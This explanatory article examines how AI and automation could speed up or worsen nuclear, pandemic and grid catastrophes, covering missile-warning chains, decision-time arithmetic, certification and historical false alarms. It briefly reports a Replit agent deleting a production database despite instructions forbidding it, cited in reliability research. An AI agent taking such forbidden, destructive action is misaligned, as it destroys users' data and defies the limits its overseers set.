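# How AI and Automation Could Speed Up or Worsen Nuclear, Pandemic and Infrastructure Catastrophes

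## What it means for AI to speed up or worsen a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgement, such as recognising an object on a radar screen, forecasting an epidemic or drafting a plan. Armed forces, health agencies and electricity companies relied on simpler automation for decades before they began adding AI to it. They use both in systems meant to prevent or contain nuclear war, pandemics and the collapse of infrastructure such as a power grid. A machine in such a system can make a catastrophe more likely, bring it on faster or increase the damage, but it can also do the opposite. The effect depends a good deal on what the machine does and how long people have to catch its mistakes.

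### From detection to recovery

The three kinds of emergency differ greatly, but the people handling them go through the same six steps. They detect that something is happening, assess what it is, advise whoever is in charge, decide, act and, afterwards, recover. Each field has its own version of the list. For American nuclear weapons, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes a system used to collect information on threats, pass it to the president, advise on response options and send the president's choice to the forces. This system is usually called NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), and it consists of the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) sets out a shorter list used by researchers who study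 people working with machines: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Neither list includes recovery, though much of the harm can occur during that step. The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025 took about 90 seconds to unfold, but restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, an engineering site.

AI can sit at any of the six steps. The US military's strategy for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three pillars called "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) places AI at the heart of "make sense", where it sorts and analyses incoming information for a commander, and notes that the strategy also aims to tie in NC3. Software in this position is a decision support system: it gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves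 the choice formally to a person. Where a person must act before the system's output takes effect, there is a "human in the loop". That arrangement guarantees a human act, though not a considered one. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system downed several friendly aircraft with human operators in the loop, as Messmer (2025) recalls in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*

The chain is also more complicated than six words suggest. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many intelligence and conventional military systems feed into them or could. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, therefore worries less about a machine controlling a launch than about leaders who do not know that AI has shaped the information they see.

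### Four kinds of harm, and a benefit

AI can make the triggering event more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would provide such help.

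AI can also shorten decision time, the minutes or days left for deliberation after allowing for detection, assessment and carrying out the order. During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used a targeting aid called the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists such tools among the reasons the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short period. A commander who gets information sooner could, in principle, spend the saved hours thinking, but the government under attack has fewer hours to work out what is happening and how far it will go. That loss matters a great deal if the government has nuclear weapons.

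People can also misjudge when to trust a machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It causes errors of omission, where nobody acts because no alert came, and errors of commission, where somebody follows bad advice. People's own skills can fade as well. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output that deserved trust, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme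 stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Finally, automation can spread damage or slow repairs. In a cascading failure, one failing part of a system overloads other parts or sends them wrong signals, so that they fail too. In the Iberian blackout, groups of generators in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and their loss raised it further. The official investigation report, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E (the association of Europe's transmission operators), found that many of the protection settings behind such disconnections did not follow the rules or did not suit the needs of the wider grid. The panel does not list AI among the causes.

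AI could also make a catastrophe less likely by helping people recognise false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that a report of five incoming American missiles was false. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that such a tool could help operators rule out false tracks and attend to credible ones. This is a design aim, and no error rate has been published yet.

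### Rules, classifiers, language models and agents

The oldest automation follows fixed rules written by engineers, such as disconnecting equipment when the voltage passes a set limit. The same input always gives the same output, so investigators can replay a failure and find the rule at fault. Problems arise when events fall outside what the designers anticipated. Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when a grid is short of power. It switched on during the blackout but could not help because the problem was excess voltage. The Soviet Union applied similar rules to its nuclear forces through a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Austin Long, a nuclear-policy scholar at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that once someone had activated Perimetr and certain conditions held, it would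 enable a launch without further action by the leadership.

A trained classifier has no such written rule. Engineers give it many labelled examples, and it learns statistical patterns that separate, say, missiles from everything else. Many classifiers are neural networks, and it is hard to reconstruct how a neural network reached an output. The characteristic weakness of trained classifiers is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the situation it now faces. Messmer points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a warning system would have to learn from peacetime or from other kinds of crises. In a nuclear crisis, it would still return an answer in its usual format, however unfamiliar the situation.

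Large language models are AI systems trained to predict text; people use them to answer questions, write and act through software. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that a false statement from such a model is not a malfunction, because the model only predicts which symbol is likely to come next and was not designed to seek the truth. This is a good reason to read the output with caution, but it says little about how often the output is right. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image. Users therefore cannot assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easy one, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

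An agent is usually a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or spend money over many steps, so its errors are actions. For example, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident, among others, as a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

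Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, finding the share *p* of runs in which it succeeds, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed half the time can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, because every *p* is 1 or 0, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. An agent with an even chance at every task scores 0, because every *p* is 0.5. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, the researchers found that overall reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Stronger agents have appeared since, so the levels will have changed. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise score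 well.

### Minutes, days and seconds

A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. To retaliate before the missile lands, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, communicate, decide and launch within that time. Analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Software that shortened the assessment by two minutes would give the president at least a fifth more time to decide, if both minutes went to the decision. This time limit applies to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. In other scenarios, Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks.

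Outbreaks unfold more slowly. Health agencies in several countries use a target called 7-1-7, which *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* describes as detecting a suspected event within 7 days of its emergence, notifying the public health authority within 1 day, and completing seven early response actions within another 7 days. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that half of 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025 met all three limits. In Liberia, over the same 18 months, the median time to detection was 6 days and the slowest case took 69. Because they have days to respond, health officials who doubt a machine's alert can call a clinic or wait for a test. Faster software also helps less when something else causes the delay. Liberia did not apply 7-1-7 to four outbreaks, which *Adoption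 and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection* attributes mainly to laboratories that lacked reagents and had to send samples abroad.

A grid can collapse in less time than an operator needs to read the alarms. On 28 April 2025, Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces one second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. No operator could have deliberated in that interval, so human judgement enters such a system earlier, when engineers choose the settings. The blackout also gives a reason for more automation. Spain had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but operators connect them by hand. About 42% of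 their capacity was still unconnected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that manual switching took too long to bring it in.

### Whether AI buys time or uses it up

Some argue that AI gives leaders time and removes human error. Messmer, despite the worries about neural networks, thinks that quicker and fuller analysis of warning data could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, expects AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst can. Long adds that American missile warning is already highly automated, and that the risk of an AI false alarm is likely modest compared with the risk of one from the existing system. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, would use AI for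 advice as well as warning. Peters wants models to estimate how an adversary would react to a given strike, as one input for commanders, and calls it irresponsible not to use them if they predict better than people do.

The opposing view is that AI leaves less time for decisions and hides errors. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, foresees commanders under pressure choosing from algorithm-generated options that leave out creative solutions, and relying on systems well known for presenting wrong answers confidently. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay in responding to a possible escalation (a move to a more intense or dangerous level of conflict) can calm it, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and restrained. Shanahan fears that errors will spread between connected systems during a crisis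 too short for anyone to ask where an assessment came from.

Some of this disagreement arises because people are judging different steps. The roundtable reached no single verdict and advised people to specify the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* likewise finds that automating how information is gathered and analysed, or how an action is carried out, brings more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), aids for gathering and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even at 70% reliability. These findings support Long's case about sensors more than Peters's case about advice, although 70% reliability would be unacceptable in a missile warning system.

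Peters's condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Peters imagines a model that predicts a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan after an American strike on a Chinese naval base, and a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam. Checking such figures would require enough cases to see whether outcomes rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. There have not been enough nuclear crises to do this.

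The time that machines save in a crisis won't necessarily go to deliberation. A military can use it to set itself tighter deadlines, and if its rival does the same, both end up as hurried as before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that competition over AI will reduce the time for crisis decisions, though it acknowledges that delegating those decisions to machines could make them more rational. It also relays a counterexample from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which a machine that assumed rational actors might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. Those officials had days to decide, whereas under launch on warning, less than ten minutes can separate a mistaken assessment from an irreversible order.

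## How a nuclear warning reaches a leader, and where AI enters

A nuclear warning passes through sensors, command posts and conference calls before the president gets a few minutes to decide how to respond. Outsiders know more about the American process than any other country's, although the US government keeps many of its procedures secret. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, imagines a Russian first strike and traces the American response from the first ambiguous heat signals to the arming of the weapons.

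The chain has to satisfy two requirements that often conflict. Positive control means that the forces can always use nuclear weapons exactly as the president orders. Negative control means that nobody can ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation. An extra code check makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it could also block or delay a genuine order. AI raises the same problem. Software that deletes false missile tracks from a screen helps negative control, but it undermines positive control if it deletes a real one.

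### Heat and radar

The first sign of a missile attack would probably come from the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of rocket engines. Automation in this step dates back to at least the 1970s, when an earlier generation of satellites used software to pick out missile exhaust from the background. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States then search for the missiles themselves by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes.

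American procedure requires a warning to rest on independent evidence from both infrared satellites and radar, a rule called dual phenomenology. Because the two work by different physics, a single fault should not cause a false warning from both. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look like hot exhaust to an infrared satellite, but it returns no radar echo. Orbiting debris does return an echo, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect.

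The rule adds delay because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Radar confirmation of a launch from deep inside Russia comes some minutes after the satellite report, and software cannot shorten that wait. Confirmation is harder where there are no radars. The United States has shut down its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a system that can travel partway around the Earth in orbit, which would let it approach from the south.

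Today's warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi explains. Several projects aim to improve the automatic part, including Northrop Grumman's software for removing false tracks and the Missile Defense Agency's experiments with algorithms that separate missile trajectories from clutter. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to search sensor readings for signs of faulty equipment. Checking for faulty equipment looks especially useful, because technical failures caused several past false alarms. The public does not know whether any of these tools runs in the operational warning system, or how often they produce errors.

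Data fusion, which merges data from many sensors into one picture, is more ambitious. In 2021 NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, tested AI for this in a series of experiments focused largely on very fast missiles and drones. FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats* quotes NORAD's commander, Glen VanHerck, as saying that the approach gives leaders more time to decide. It probably can, but it could also undermine the two-sensor rule. If a single learned model combines satellite and radar data into one score, a flaw in the model affects both kinds of evidence, and officers who see only the score lose their independent check. Hays says that fusion software must preserve the corroboration from separate sensors. Operators would therefore need to see each sensor's readings as well as the combined result.

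### Conferences, options and codes

When the sensors report something serious, officers open a conference over secure lines to assess the data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, where they confirm the details and coordinate a response. They oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. These calls link the president and the defence secretary with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Each call follows a script so that people pass on the critical facts, record decisions and complete the required checks even under great stress. Officers can also end the process early, as they did in 1979 after a training tape set off a false alarm.

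The president may join before the evidence is complete. According to Hays, an infrared satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president.

A military aide stays close to the president with the "football", a briefcase that contains war plans and secure communications equipment. The president can choose a prepared strike plan or ask for one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. To give the order, the president reads codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The codes only confirm the president's identity, so an order can be authenticated even if the warning is false or the choice is unwise.

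In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle, which they expect AI to speed up throughout. When a satellite detects a launch, decision-support software works out where the missile is heading, and targeting software can then reorder the possible targets for retaliation. Hays imagines something closer to a war game running almost in real time, which would estimate how an adversary might react to each American move. Strategic Command is exploring AI for decision support, though nobody outside the government can say how far that exploration has gone. The United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

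Once the president has chosen, the command center turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once. Aircraft trailing long wire antennas transmit it at very low frequencies, which can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together at critical points, and most of the weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent arming without the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

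Engineers designed the locks to slow things down, so speeding up this step is not obviously an improvement. Defending the communications network is a better use for AI. Scharre and Depp (2026) say the Pentagon is still making progress in using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has been developing software agents that defend important networks without waiting for a person. Other tools could send messages around a jammed or damaged link.

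Hays rates even the automatic rerouting of communications as a medium risk, because the software might accidentally leave out a key decision-maker. Authority would then in effect pass to whoever was still connected, though nobody had chosen to transfer it.

### A budget of minutes

Written as a sum, the president's decision time under launch on warning is:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + briefing + execution)

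In this table, "execution" means authenticating the order, sending it and launching the missiles from their silos. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and the Congressional Research Service says the president would have less than ten of those minutes. The government does not publish how the rest are divided, so the table uses an invented split to show the arithmetic.

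| Case (all figures in minutes) | Flight time or deadline | Detection | Assessment | Briefing | Execution | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile, no AI | 30 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| AI saves three minutes of assessment | 30 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| AI, and the missile arrives three minutes sooner | 27 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| AI, and the military must launch three minutes before impact | 27 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
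| AI, and a submarine fires from near the coast | 15 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −3 |

In the second row, AI gives the president twelve minutes instead of nine. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people, which is probably the best use of the extra time. In the next two rows, the president has only nine minutes again, in one case because the weapon is faster and in the other because the president's own side sets an earlier deadline, perhaps fearing that the first warheads will destroy its command posts. In both cases, the chain now depends on software that it did not need before.

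A negative number means that the order could not take effect before impact, even if the president decided instantly. Without AI the last row would read −6, so the software saves three minutes but still leaves the president no time to decide. To launch in time, the military would have to shorten other steps too. Otherwise it would have to absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, which is called a second strike. Some weapons could leave even less time than the table allows. The political scientist Nathan Orlando writes that advanced hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could cut the window to three minutes, according to a Russian-language summary of his article by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*.

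The sum is simpler than reality in two respects. First, the steps overlap. Staff can prepare the briefing while others are still assessing the attack, so a faster assessment helps only if somebody is waiting for it. If officers are waiting for radar to confirm the satellite report, better software for the satellite data wouldn't save any time. They could save time by acting without the radar confirmation, but they would lose the protection of the two-sensor rule. Hays warns that automation built for speed could bypass the sensors that corroborate the first indications.

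Second, the deadline depends partly on policy. The United States does not say whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first nuclear explosions or ride out the whole attack before responding, an ambiguity Hays describes as deliberate. A president willing to wait does not have to decide before impact, provided some leaders, weapons and communications survive.

Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that AI may shorten the time for decisions by letting adversaries improve their cyberattacks or speed up their targeting, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

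### What the Pentagon is buying

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, is requesting software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline in September 2026. The unit finds that existing tools struggle to tell apart objects flying close together and to keep their threat models current. New data should reach the operator's screen within five seconds of arriving, preferably two. The software must also stay stable when the data flow jumps from 20 or 30 megabytes a minute to about 5 gigabytes.

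Five seconds is very little compared with an assessment that takes minutes. If the software works as planned, people will probably spend most of the remaining time deciding whether to believe it. The time saved would then depend on how much they trust it. The unit asks for visible reasoning, a record of where the data came from and a confidence score on each alert, all of which might help earn that trust.

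The same alerts must be able to go to an analyst for approval, to a person who supervises and can step in, or straight into an automated process. One command post could therefore keep a human in the loop while another runs the same software without one. The call covers missile threats but does not mention nuclear command. However, the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists both missile threat assessment and running the NC3 enterprise among Strategic Command's missions, so a tool bought for one could easily be adopted for the other.

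Contractors are also partnering with AI companies. In July, Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with Camgian to build AI into air and missile defence, and BAE has formed a similar one with Scale AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

Strategic Command has talked about AI with growing enthusiasm. In March 2025 its then commander, Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping the authority. Saltini and colleagues point out that this was the first of the command's annual statements to include a section on NC3 and AI. Cotton also spoke of bridging the gap towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that adoption had not got far. Correll, who took over in December 2025, named integrating AI as part of a modernisation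 effort that also covers NC3 and all three types of nuclear force, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

Nuclear AI may be a lower priority than these statements suggest. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has already begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons establishment, but this is weak support. OpenAI's agreement lets cleared researchers at three national laboratories test its models on advanced research, and Anthropic's project evaluated how its model performed in the nuclear domain and what risks it posed. The laboratories design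 and maintain warheads, but they do not run the warning satellites or transmit the president's orders.

Shanahan's September 2025 assessment fits the public record better. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but considered indirect use through neighbouring systems all but certain. The Defense Innovation Unit's project would be one such route, and the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces, which aims to include NC3, is another.

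### Certifying software that keeps changing

The military has a formal process for certifying that a system is fit for nuclear command, though the detailed rules are secret. Certification should establish that the system will do exactly what its designers intended, even in a crisis or under attack, without adding error or ambiguity to the chain. The infrared warning satellites have passed it, and so have the protected communications satellites and the sensors, mostly aboard GPS satellites, that detect nuclear explosions.

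The process was designed for closed systems, in which the military knows every part from the sensor to the user, and it suits learned models poorly. Engineers have no written rules to check a trained classifier against, so testers have to rely heavily on samples of its behaviour, and demonstrating a very low error rate takes an enormous sample. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it errs less than once in 10,000 cases, they would need about 30,000 trials without an error. With no real nuclear attack to learn from, testers could run that many trials in simulation, but the result would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

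Retraining also complicates certification. The Defense Innovation Unit considers it an advantage if a vendor can monitor, retrain and redeploy its models automatically. This is sensible for most military software, because adversaries keep building new missiles. But a retrained model in a certified nuclear system may behave differently from the one that passed the tests, so the old results are no longer good evidence of how it will behave. The military could freeze the model and let it become outdated, or test it again after every update, which would remove much of the benefit of updating it quickly. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme looks for ways to certify learning systems in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Hays regards such methods as a prerequisite for trusting AI with stakes this high.

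Commercial satellites strain the process for different reasons. The present warning system relies on a few expensive satellites, which John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is therefore moving towards many more sensors in several orbits, some of them commercial. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, the Defense Innovation Unit asked industry in February for cheap missile-tracking sensors based on commercial products and hopes to demonstrate them in orbit within two years. Such a network would be harder for an enemy to blind, which is good for positive control. But the military may not control a company's suppliers or software updates as closely as its own, and Hays finds that the armed forces are deploying these networks faster than anyone is working out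 how to certify them.

Officers must then decide how much weight to give uncertified satellites when several of them report a launch but a certified one detects nothing. Ignoring those reports would waste evidence that might be right. Counting them as the required second source could be worse, because infrared satellites all rely on the same physics, and whatever causes a false reading in one may affect the others. Additional satellites can make the heat signal more reliable, but they cannot replace radar as an independent check.

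### Russia, China and shorter distances

Far less is public about other countries. Russia, like the United States, has a vast, decades-old system that connects hundreds of sites and puts one person in charge of the decision, according to Saltini and colleagues. Russia's best-known automated system is the Soviet-era Perimetr. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command while the United States does not. The usual case for such a system, as Orlando gives it, is that retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command chain had failed. A system can do this with fixed rules, so outsiders can infer little from Perimetr about whether Russia has put learned models into its warning system.

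China has a much simpler system with no Cold War equipment to work around, so Saltini and colleagues expect it to be able to adopt new technology quickly. China could therefore move faster than the United States, but this is not evidence that it has. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover what software may do with warning data before that decision.

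India and Pakistan have more centralised arrangements, with command posts close to their political leaders. They therefore have less equipment to modernise, but a greater risk that one failure could disable the whole chain. A missile could also fly between them in far less time than from Russia to the United States, so even an instant assessment might leave leaders no time to decide before impact.

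## False alarms and how much an alarm should be believed

A fast warning helps only if officers know how much to believe it. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Four events in that period escalated to a threat assessment conference with senior commanders: a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, a simulated attack appeared on live screens, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and a computer chip failed.

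### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House memos, reports that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Officers at two other command posts noticed discrepancies within a minute, and a conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to give its own assessment that there was no attack.

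Ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoir that an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, the aide called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account and corrects press reports that somebody had simply loaded the wrong tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

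The chip failed the following year, in a NORAD communications computer. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Six minutes after the first report it showed 2,020, and six minutes after that the Pentagon's display showed 200. The Pentagon's display soon showed 220 long-range missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

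Officers had good reason to doubt the alarm because the sensors showed nothing, the reported numbers followed no plausible sequence, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defence Secretary Brown (1980) told the president that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. Bomber crews had already started their engines, and the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false report. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had triggered the takeoff procedure.

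Engineers then installed software to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. The error came back, the new software missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers because its data arrived by another route, and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

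The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a new satellite system, which reported one American missile launch and then four more. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research group, explains that clouds were reflecting sunlight, and the reports came one after another as different clouds caught the light. Petrov, the officer on duty, decided in less than five minutes that the report was false, "largely on a guess", according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He thought the United States would start a war with far more than five missiles, and he doubted the satellites. Ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, but it could not have detected real missiles until minutes later. The National Security Archive says Petrov could relax only about 23 minutes after his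 decision, when the missiles should already have landed.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts that the Soviet Union was set up to retaliate as quickly as many accounts assume when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. If leaders believed an alarm, they could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before transmitting that order. Almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are public, so Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews, and some doubt remains about what leaders would have done that night.

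In the fourth case, the sensors correctly detected a rocket. Norwegian and American scientists launched it on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights, but on Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had worried that a single missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. They tracked the rocket and established that it was flying away from Russia. Most of the accounts in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) say this took minutes, though one gives half an hour for the whole episode.

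President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In an interview with Russia Matters, Podvig said he thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and rated the danger at 3 out of 10. Podvig also finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day.

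There is a similar disagreement about the American alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, his testimony as head of the government's audit office, Bowsher (1985) said that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because crews can start a bomber's engines without anyone being close to ordering an attack. The record does show that the military could go on responding to an alarm even when officers knew it was false.

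### Working out the odds

How likely is it that an alarm is real? The answer depends on the sensor's accuracy, but also on the base rate, which is how common attacks are before anyone considers the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one in a thousand days without an attack. Over a million days, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. So only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days. These figures, like the others in this table, are invented.

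| Case | Chance of attack that day | Chance of detecting it | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors, peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
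| Two sensors and a shared AI model, peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a big engineering achievement, but 99 alarms in 100 would still be false. A crisis changes the odds far more. The sensor in the third row is no better than the one in the first, but its alarm is as likely to be true as false because an attack has become a thousand times more likely. Two advisers who see the same screen can therefore reach very different conclusions if one thinks war is possible that week and the other doesn't. Better sensors cannot settle their disagreement about how likely an attack was before the alarm.

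Even a 50% chance of nuclear attack is a terrible basis for an irreversible launch, but a 0.1% chance is worth a few minutes of checking and perhaps some minor precautions. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines as such a precaution, since the aircraft would have only minutes to escape. But the other side may be watching. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with one of their own, an official would not rule it out. By Bayes' rule, a precaution that the other side detects raises its estimate that an attack is coming, which makes its next false alarm more believable.

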